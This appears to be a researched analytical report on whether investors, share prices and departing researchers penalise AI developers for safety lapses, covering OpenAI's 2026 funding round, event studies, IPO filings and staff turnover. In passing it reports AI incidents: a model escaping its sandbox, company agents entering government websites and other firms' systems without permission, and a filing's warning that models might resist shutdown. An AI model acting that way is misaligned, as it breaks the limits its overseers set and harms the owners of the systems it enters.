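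The new figure can't fully explain the timing of the cut, because Landymore writes that OpenAI gave it to investors in September, while still seeking the higher price. But the public learned of it only in October, and AI stocks fell on the news, according to an earlier SiliconANGLE article that Deutscher links to. The market's fall and OpenAI's revenue problem therefore overlap as explanations for the cut.

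Investors then had to decide whether to buy OpenAI shares or wait for Anthropic's. Dina reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its funding round before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors. It failed to do so, and comparison with Anthropic made OpenAI look expensive. Including share-based pay, OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with roughly $567 million at Anthropic. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other.

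Safety concerns fit the timing less well. The attack on Hugging Face came two months before the press reported talks at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI had also paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that in the second half of September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and that it paused training again and held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. During those two weeks, the reported price rose to $1.4 trillion. It fell only after the stock market had peaked and the revenue figure had become public.

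In the press accounts, investors worried about how fast OpenAI was spending, its opaque finances, its ambiguous annualised figures and its non-binding spending commitments. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that some were also annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower price as a benefit to them. No investor in these accounts mentions Hugging Face, the training pauses or the shelved model. Some may still have reacted late to the incidents, because large investors can take weeks to examine a company.

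Several of these complaints are about honesty. Investors seem to have become less willing to believe OpenAI, and that probably cost it money, but the statements they doubted were about its revenue. This fits the British penalties, where companies lost value for misleading their own investors but almost none for wronging third parties.

OpenAI's focus on safety may also have affected the round. The company cited that focus when it put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Its investors will therefore wait longer before they can easily sell their shares, and a shelved model brings in no sales in the meantime. If either of these made the round less attractive, the cause was OpenAI's caution rather than reputational damage from breaking a pledge. Losing investment for being cautious would encourage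 a developer to be less careful next time.

Fear of regulation may also have made the round harder to fill after the US midterm elections in early November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* mentions worries about new obstacles to building data centres, and Landymore mentions a possible regulatory crackdown. The summer's AI incidents may have made one more likely. Investors would then have been reacting to the expected cost of new laws, which careful developers would also bear.

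### November 2023

Private investors once reacted strongly to a dispute over whether OpenAI's leadership could be trusted, but they sided with the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's structure was meant to let the board make such a decision. Investors had no seats on the board, and OpenAI had warned them that it might be wise to treat their money as a donation, because its mission came before their profits.

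The investors had other kinds of influence. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Within three days it had offered Altman a job and made clear that OpenAI's staff could join him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the crisis put in doubt a purchase of staff shares at the $86 billion valuation, which the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead. Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return. By 22 November he was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

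Investors couldn't have done this alone, because they had no vote. The pressure on the board depended on both Microsoft's offer of jobs to the staff and the staff's willingness to leave. Together, Microsoft and the staff could have left the board in charge of a company with almost no employees.

Accounts differ on whether safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors explained very little at the time, so investors had no published breach to assess. Investors still wanted Altman back, although they knew that the people responsible for putting the mission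 before profit no longer trusted him.

OpenAI's investors have also had little incentive to punish the company since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from some of the same funds and technology companies, including suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia, according to The Straits Times. A fund that owns shares in both doesn't have to decide which developer it trusts more. A chip supplier earns more when developers build faster, so it has a reason not to ask them to slow down. In theory, a fund with shares in every developer should worry more about safety, because one company's accident could bring regulation that hurts all of them. But the fund would have to press all the developers at once, and each could look for other investors.

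For most of this period, plenty of other investors were available. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI ‘gold rush’* (2025) called OpenAI's March 2025 round "a gold rush of epic proportions." Investors feared missing out, and one who demanded an outside safety audit would probably have lost their place to one who didn't. In October 2024 OpenAI could even set conditions of its own, and reportedly asked its backers not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI.

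### The conditions investors set

Investors do attach conditions to their money, but the best-known ones concern OpenAI's structure and its plans to go public. SoftBank could reduce its investment in the March 2025 round if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business by the end of that year. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in 2026, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.

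Under Amazon's condition, OpenAI can't collect that $35 billion until it lists its shares or reaches artificial general intelligence, so delaying the listing out of caution could also delay the money. Altman still argued in September that staying private helps with safety, because a private company can make decisions that don't serve its shareholders, according to Ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. He may be right that a public company would find a pause harder to defend. But OpenAI still has to persuade private investors every few months to cover its losses, which limits how long it can ignore their interests.

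OpenAI restructured in October 2025, as SoftBank had wanted. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the plan, obtained the safety conditions. OpenAI committed that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and that a safety committee could stop the release of a model.

Investors had their best chance in years to ask for something similar in OpenAI's autumn 2026 funding round, because the company needed their money and was struggling to get it. They got a lower price and more time. According to Ehsan, OpenAI has not published the terms, so some investors may have asked for safety commitments in private.

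Funders have paid for a say over safety before. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and as part of the deal Holden Karnofsky, who later helped design Anthropic's pause pledge, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had long warned about the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Developers needed far less money then. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have been less than 0.3% of the first $11 billion OpenAI raised in November 2026.

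## Share prices, prospectuses and shareholder pressure

People who buy shares on a stock exchange can sell them within seconds if they stop trusting a company, vote at its annual meeting, and sue if its filings misled them. They can't set conditions as Open Philanthropy did. Until 2026 the main frontier developers with listed shares were Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta, which both earn most of their money from advertising. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, while OpenAI is still private.

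### Event studies of AI incidents

A few researchers have used event studies to measure what AI failures cost listed companies. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services and found that these failures lowered the companies' market value. Recent failures lowered it more than older ones, and small companies' share prices fell more than those of large ones. Inaccurate results cost companies most, followed by safety failures, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment.

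That ranking sorts the cases by what went wrong rather than by who was harmed. Inaccurate results usually hurt customers who relied on the service, so their top ranking is what we would expect from the British penalties. But a safety failure in a self-driving taxi could injure a passenger or a pedestrian, and the study puts both in the same category.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger loss, an average abnormal return of −21.04% at five American firms. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, a single collapse could produce most of that average. For example, four losses of 2% and one of 97% would average about 21%. The affected firms were also at higher risk of bankruptcy than others, and some may have been in trouble before their AI failed.

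Another study found almost no share-price reaction, but its test was too weak to detect one of normal size. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European regulators imposed on listed companies between 2020 and 2022. The researchers measured abnormal returns from five trading days before each fine to five days after. The returns were statistically significant for only three fines, and the researchers concluded that markets do not punish unethical uses of AI.

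Earlier studies of corporate misconduct had typically found share-price losses of 1–2%, which ordinary fluctuations over eleven days easily hide. The published test statistics imply that Orange, the steadiest share in the sample, would have had to fall about 5% for the result to be statistically significant. For Meta's shares, when the company was fined €405 million in September 2022, the threshold was about 24%.

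The 31 results average a loss of 2.1%, roughly what the earlier studies found. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce an average that far from zero about one time in ten. So the data are compatible with either a penalty of the usual size or no penalty.

The three significant results are also doubtful. One is an abnormal loss of 8.9% at Google linked to a €5 million fine in March 2020, when the pandemic was upsetting share prices everywhere. Another is for a €746 million fine on Amazon, which the study dates to February 2022, although Amazon had disclosed it the previous July. The sample is also only loosely about AI, because the researchers treated serious violations of European data protection law as violations of AI ethics. It includes, for example, British Airways' fine for a data breach. Most of the victims were people whose data the companies held, so the study can't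 show how investors react when an AI system harms outsiders.

Méndez-Suárez and colleagues also found that repeat offenders suffered less. Each additional fine was associated with an abnormal return about four percentage points higher. They suggest that investors had come to see fines as an ordinary cost of business. But they counted each company's fines over the whole three years, including any imposed after the return was measured, so investors could not have been reacting to that total.

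Research on hacking gives another reason for caution. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the average loss after a cyber incident was highly significant under the usual method but not after a statistical correction. Data breaches, the incidents most likely to hurt a company's own customers, were among the exceptions that remained particularly costly.

### What would show in Alphabet's share price

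In September 2026 Alphabet confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. The immediate victims were other businesses, as in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The following month, Alphabet's shares fell 12% after it published its quarterly results.

An AI incident would have to be very expensive to cause anything like that 12% fall. In the two Google fines in Méndez-Suárez and colleagues' sample, Google's abnormal return normally varied by one to two percentage points a day, so a one-day loss of less than 2–4% would be hard to distinguish from chance. For a company worth $3 trillion, a loss of up to $60–120 billion could therefore go unnoticed. The 12% figure is not adjusted for movement in the market, but it is far outside the normal range.

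Most scandals cost companies much less than that. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million, which is 0.003% of the value of a $3 trillion company. Investors reacted more strongly when influential media reported the story, when the incident was severe and when it was financially material. The last finding comes closest to separating harm to a firm's own business from harm to outsiders, and it suggests that investors pay attention to an incident mainly when it threatens the firm's profits.

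Investors do respond to other news about AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose shares tend to rise and fall with developments in AI with companies whose shares don't. When Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI released a major model, shares in the more exposed companies outperformed the others by 1.7% over the following five days. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it. Releases by other developers had less effect. Investors therefore seem to follow frontier developers' releases closely enough to revalue other companies, so they probably hear about these developers' safety incidents too.

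### What a risk factor proves

Companies that list their shares in the United States must tell investors about their material risks, describing each in a passage called a risk factor. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares.

A company may be sued for leaving out an important risk but loses very little by warning about something that never happens, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that could plausibly go wrong. A risk factor is evidence that the company thought leaving out the risk might be legally dangerous, but it does not show that the company expects the loss or how large the loss would be.

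*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The National Law Review reports that damage to reputation is the AI risk companies mention most often, with 38% of the S&P 500 naming it. A company can name this risk without having lost customers over an AI scandal.

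Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well the warnings match what goes wrong. They sorted 1,901 AI incidents at listed companies by type of risk and checked whether the companies' filings had named the same type before the incident or in the next report. AI models did most of the sorting, and human coders who checked samples largely agreed with them. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Alphabet's filings had named the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of the harms to society.

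The companies may have judged correctly that harm to society would cost them nothing. If so, the filings reflect the same division as the British penalties, with investors hearing about harm to others only when it is likely to hurt the company. The study measured what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them, so the filings may have left out some expensive risks.

Companies also say little about incidents that have already happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 American companies for a year and found that the companies' filings specifically described only four, fewer than 2%. More severe incidents were no more likely to appear in filings, but the study found only seven substantive disclosures of any kind, too few to test this properly. Most of the seven involved a measurable financial loss or formal legal action.

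The two expensive cases were at Zillow and Cruise. Zillow, a property website, lost about $304 million after its pricing algorithm led it to pay too much for houses. At Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi business, the reported cost was about $478 million after a car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The pedestrian was not a customer, but harm to an outsider can still cost a listed company a great deal if a regulator can stop it from operating.

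A general warning may even limit the fall in a company's share price after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps the warning had already lowered the price, or the companies that warn investors are large ones, whose shares move less anyway.

But a company can't always rely on a vague warning. If it describes a risk as hypothetical after the harm has already occurred, it may be misleading its investors. In 2019 Facebook paid the American securities regulator, the SEC, $100 million to settle such a case over the misuse of its users' data. A newly listed developer therefore takes on a legal risk that it did not have when its promises appeared only on its website. If it falsely tells shareholders that it follows its safety framework, they can sue,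 but only for their own losses.

### SpaceX and the Grok images

Several weeks before going public, SpaceX addressed the Grok scandal in its prospectus, acknowledging allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images without consent, including images of children. It warned that the resulting inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*. This warning is more informative than most risk factors because it includes a loss that had already happened. The passage was unclear about whether all of SpaceX or only xAI might lose access.

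SpaceX warned of danger from regulators. Authorities in Ireland, Canada, Britain, Brazil, France and California had opened investigations. The company had little reason to warn about losing users, since Grok's share of the American market rose during the scandal.

Before SpaceX's share offering, former OpenAI employees and AI safety groups urged investors in a letter to ask the company for a safety plan. The letter may have put off some buyers, but SpaceX still raised $75 billion in June.

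After xAI merged with SpaceX, even investors who were worried about Grok were mostly buying a rocket and satellite business. Private investors had valued xAI at about $230 billion in January, and by April SpaceX expected to be worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed. That made xAI roughly 13% of the company, though the proportion is approximate because the valuations come from different months. A scandal that destroyed a tenth of xAI's value would have reduced SpaceX's by about 1.3%, which is well within the normal movement of a large technology share. A merger can therefore hide a reputational penalty, because shareholders can't sell their stake in xAI without also selling their stake in the rest of SpaceX.

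### Anthropic's first day

Anthropic is a better test, since AI models are nearly its whole business. It went public nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83. It sold about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls this the largest public offering on record. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

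Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, which was 13% below the opening price but 17% above the offer price. Major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, so a rising market can't explain the gain over the offer price. At the opening price the company was worth about $2 trillion, including shares it had promised to staff. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

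None of this measures what dropping the pledge cost Anthropic, because the company had no daily share price in February, and by November investors were weighing the decision together with nine months of very fast growth. We can conclude only that any penalty was too small to prevent a record offering priced above the planned range.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models might improve faster than its safeguards, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. It also lists the possible loss of key staff and its dependence on a few large customers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that AI could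 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown".

Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. Some of Anthropic's are unusual, but the number of pages is little indication of how worried the company is. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found it repetitive and thought it played down the dangers. By his account, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. His reading is compatible with the alarmed headlines, since a filing can list many possible disasters and still give investors the impression that none of them is likely.

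Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. This is the industry-wide loss that Klein and Leffler described. If Anthropic is right, its shareholders have a financial interest in how carefully OpenAI and xAI behave, but they can't do much about it because they have no vote at either company.

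Anthropic's share price can now react to an accusation within seconds, but researchers cannot yet study such reactions properly. One day of trading shows only that demand for the shares was strong, and an event study needs a longer record of ordinary trading. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues used returns going back 250 trading days before each event. By that standard, the first sound event study of Anthropic would have to examine an event in late 2027.

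Some of that demand doesn't depend on trust, because index funds buy shares in whatever companies an index contains. Intropic, a firm that analyses these funds, estimates that by the end of the year they will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. The funds can't sell shares in response to a broken promise, so they have to vote if they want to object.

### Why shareholder votes change little

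Shareholders of an American company can propose a resolution for its annual meeting. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore one that passes, and shareholders proposing resolutions on AI have usually asked only for a report. The investment firm Arjuna Capital brought similar proposals to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, asking each company to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information and on how well the company was dealing with that risk. The proposal won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet in mid-2024.

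The results look similar but aren't directly comparable, because the companies distribute voting power differently. Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and nearly four-fifths of the votes went against the proposal without a founder's block deciding the result. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control slightly more than half at Alphabet. If all three founders voted against the proposals, at least 44% of the other votes at Meta and about 37% at Alphabet must have been in favour.

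Support among outside shareholders was therefore higher than in the overall vote, though apparently still short of a majority at Alphabet and possibly at Meta. The proposals would have failed even if every outside shareholder had backed them. These votes were about misinformation, and investors might feel differently about tests for dangerous capabilities or a promise to pause.

A founder can control a company in this way with a small part of its shares. Someone who owns 10% of the shares has about 53% of the votes if each of those shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. SpaceX uses this ratio. The holders of its ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board, and Elon Musk can decide any matter that requires shareholder approval, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Because he has that much control, SpaceX is exempt from some of Nasdaq's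 corporate governance rules, and it said it intended to use the exemptions.

Anthropic achieves much the same result with a single share. Mowshowitz explains that its Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. The founders, who own about 10% of the company, decide together how to vote it. If every other shareholder voted for a resolution on safety and the founders opposed it, the resolution would get 49.9% of the votes and fail. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest backers, hold non-voting shares.

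Shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders, whether they wanted the company to be more cautious or to sell a dangerous model. The founders could therefore choose to keep a promise that cost the other owners money. Whether this makes the company safer depends almost entirely on what those few people want. They also have a lot to lose if the share price falls, since their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

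Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, also acts as a check by electing a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body rather than one focused on AI safety, and notes that the founders can overrule it if the employees support them. Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters, including this one, with votes allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. In such a vote, Anthropic's staff could have more influence than the investors who had just paid $81 billion for its shares.

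## Whether safety researchers leave, and where they go

Most AI researchers can influence their employer mainly by threatening to leave, though Anthropic's employees have an unusual formal say over who directs the company. In principle, the threat of leaving should make researchers the people a developer least wants to disappoint. They know when the company has skipped a test or refused a team its chips, often months before a journalist does. Few people can train a frontier model or check one for deception, so researchers are hard to replace, and those who move to a competitor take their skills with them.

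Staff can punish a developer for breaking a pledge by resigning or by telling outsiders about the breach. A developer has reason to keep a promise when d × L > G, where d is the chance that a breach comes out and people believe it, L is the resulting loss, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. Resignations add to L, while telling outsiders raises d, as happened with OpenAI's promise of computing power.

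### Who left, and what they said

The table covers the best-known departures, so it over-represents famous people and those who explained in public why they left. It therefore can't show how common each reason is.

| Date | Who left | Developer | Reason given | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cited safety* | | | | |
| 2020–21 | Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders | OpenAI | Wanted more careful development | Anthropic |
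| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI | Lost confidence that it would act responsibly | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of superalignment | OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Said he hoped to study poetry |
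| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher | Anthropic | Companies are racing towards AI that could kill everyone | Left the industry |
| *Gave another reason or none* | | | | |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | OpenAI | A project that mattered to him personally | Safe Superintelligence, his own company |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | OpenAI | Wanted to concentrate on alignment research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
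| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone, alignment researcher | OpenAI | None reported | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | John Jumper, Nobel laureate | Google DeepMind | None reported | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Gemini | Google | None reported | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | OpenAI | None reported | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code | Anthropic | None when she left | OpenAI |
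| *Dismissed, by their own account over safety* | | | | |
| September 2025 | Devin Kim, engineer | xAI | Says xAI fired him for raising concerns | Not reported |
| About 1 October 2026 | Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information | Not reported |

Leike's resignation is the clearest case of a developer losing a senior researcher over a disputed pledge. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute", which OpenAI had promised it. He had other grievances too, and said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time. Still, his resignation fits the idea that people punish breaches that hurt them, since the shortage kept him from doing his job while ChatGPT's users lost nothing.

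By May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. Of the ten people who had contributed to the company's December 2023 announcement of superalignment grants, not counting administrators and communications staff, only three still worked there. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his own estimate, and he had left the company four months earlier.

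OpenAI had fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov had already moved from superalignment to work on reasoning, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

The reasons for other departures are less clear. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* attributes Sutskever's resignation to a disagreement over OpenAI's commercial direction, but when he left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Both may have been tactful, since people who leave often keep shares in the company and have friends there. The table may therefore understate how much safety mattered to those who left.

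The main evidence at xAI is a lawsuit by Kim. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly criticised the company for neglecting safety while it developed Grok, and feared Grok would help people find information about weapons of mass destruction. He left in September 2025 but did not sue until the following June, days before SpaceX went public. No court had tested his claims.

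Coxon's resignation attracted by far the most attention. His post announcing it had over 115 million views within about a day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. But Coxon wasn't accusing Anthropic of breaking a pledge. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and was worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so he must have joined around May, well after the company dropped its promise to pause. He came because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The dropped promise therefore did not deter him, even though he was worried enough about extinction to resign over it.

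Sharma left Anthropic before it rewrote its policy. Barrett (2026) reported the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI safety shake-up* on 16 February, eight days before the new policy came out. Nobody listed in the table gave the end of the pause pledge as a reason for leaving.

### How staff move between developers

Famous resignations are weak evidence about the thousands of other people who work on AI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to compare how many new employees were still at each company after two years. Zeki Data, a British company that also uses public information, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published Zeki's results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

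| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | Not given |

SignalFire's figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's new employees left each year, compared with 18% at OpenAI. OpenAI's retention was about the same as that of a large technology company, so the figures give little sign of mass departures in protest. They cover 2023 and 2024, a period that includes Altman's dismissal and the end of the superalignment team but predates most of the other accusations. They also don't separate safety researchers from other employees. Meta's figure is for the whole company, and SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

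SignalFire's most quoted finding is that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It isn't clear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. If, for example, 80 of 4,000 OpenAI engineers moved to Anthropic and 10 of 1,000 Anthropic engineers moved to OpenAI, moves to Anthropic would outnumber moves to OpenAI eight to one, but an OpenAI engineer would be only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer (2% against 1%).

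The number of hires for each leaver also needs care, because a fast-growing company hires a lot of people even if its staff are unhappy. If g is a company's yearly growth and a is the share of its staff who leave, both as fractions of its staff at the start of the year, it has to hire g + a. With R hires for each leaver,

a = g / (R − 1)

This gives an annual departure rate for researchers and engineers of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios cover shorter periods. OpenAI does seem to lose these staff faster, perhaps three times as fast, and Anthropic's quicker growth can't explain all of the gap.

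The best recent evidence on retention is Zeki's from August 2026, because SignalFire (2026) did not update the retention figures. Google DeepMind's position worsened the most of any company. In early 2023 it hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Its share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%.

### Safety, money or freedom

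A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, while 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together, Meta and OpenAI took more of them than Anthropic did, though critics accuse both of weakening their safety pledges. These moves only partly fit the explanation that safety pledges drove them, because people should then leave the developers with the worst records for the one with the best.

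The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan did not mention safety. They blamed the departures on large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Many had also joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products.

DeepMind's publishing rules may also have contributed to departures. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, and that work exposing weaknesses in its products had become especially hard to publish. A researcher who left because of these restrictions would have had a reason connected to safety, even if it looked like a complaint about academic freedom.

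SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and a product that engineers like to use, but does not list safety. However, SignalFire inferred these reasons from what it heard about Anthropic and did not survey the people who moved.

In the summer of 2025, Meta started offering AI researchers packages worth over $100 million, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. Mark Zuckerberg approached some of them personally. The offers came close to testing whether money could draw researchers away from their employers. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and said his employees were staying anyway.

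TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* treats Anthropic's 80% retention as more impressive because Amodei wouldn't match Meta's offers. But SignalFire published that figure in May, before Meta made its summer offers, so it can't show how well Anthropic kept staff despite them. Staying also involved little financial sacrifice. Shares that Anthropic employees received in February 2026 were worth nearly four times as much at the offer price in November, before dilution.

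People's responses to job offers are a better guide to where they want to work than survey answers. SignalFire put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95% in January 2026, shortly before the company dropped its pause pledge. Well-known researchers kept joining afterwards, including Jumper and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. That June, two of Jumper's former colleagues on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, followed him.

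Amodei doubts that the mission attracts people as it used to. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that he had warned staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money.

Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, left Anthropic for OpenAI about a month after OpenAI had fired three safety researchers and after a summer of incidents with its agents. She wrote that she respected OpenAI for showing that larger models work, reaching more than a billion people and caring about good products, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Safety seems to matter a lot to a small group, many of whom work on it directly. Most of the people that developers compete for choose their employer for other reasons.

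### How easily OpenAI replaced them

OpenAI shut down the superalignment team in May 2024 and moved some of its members to other teams, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. That October, it closed the team that advised on its readiness for very advanced AI when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded a small team that promoted its mission inside the company. In July 2026 it placed all its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest of many exits and disbandments.

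Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work, because its members may continue it elsewhere. Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 long-term safety staff is also more than two years old. If their number had grown as fast as OpenAI's researchers and engineers, about 97% a year, there would have been roughly 60 by August 2026. OpenAI could easily employ more safety researchers now than before the departures, even if they make up a smaller share of its staff.

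OpenAI has found people to fill its senior safety posts. When Lilian Weng, its head of safety systems, left in 2024, Heidecke took over. When he left in July 2026, Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI had also hired a head of preparedness earlier that year, according to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). But filling a post doesn't replace what the previous holder knew, and three people led safety systems in about two years.

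The departures did not slow OpenAI down either. In his memo on the July reorganisation, its chief research officer wrote that safety had become harder to coordinate partly because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at much shorter intervals. The day after the reorganisation became public, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Nothing links the two events, but it was a bad time for the company to be changing its safety leadership.

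Some people who left OpenAI later returned. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, took about 20 of its employees with her to Thinking Machines Lab. In January 2026, two of that company's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another researcher, according to *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026). Renbarger and Weber suggest that Zoph and Metz may simply have preferred a more certain payoff.

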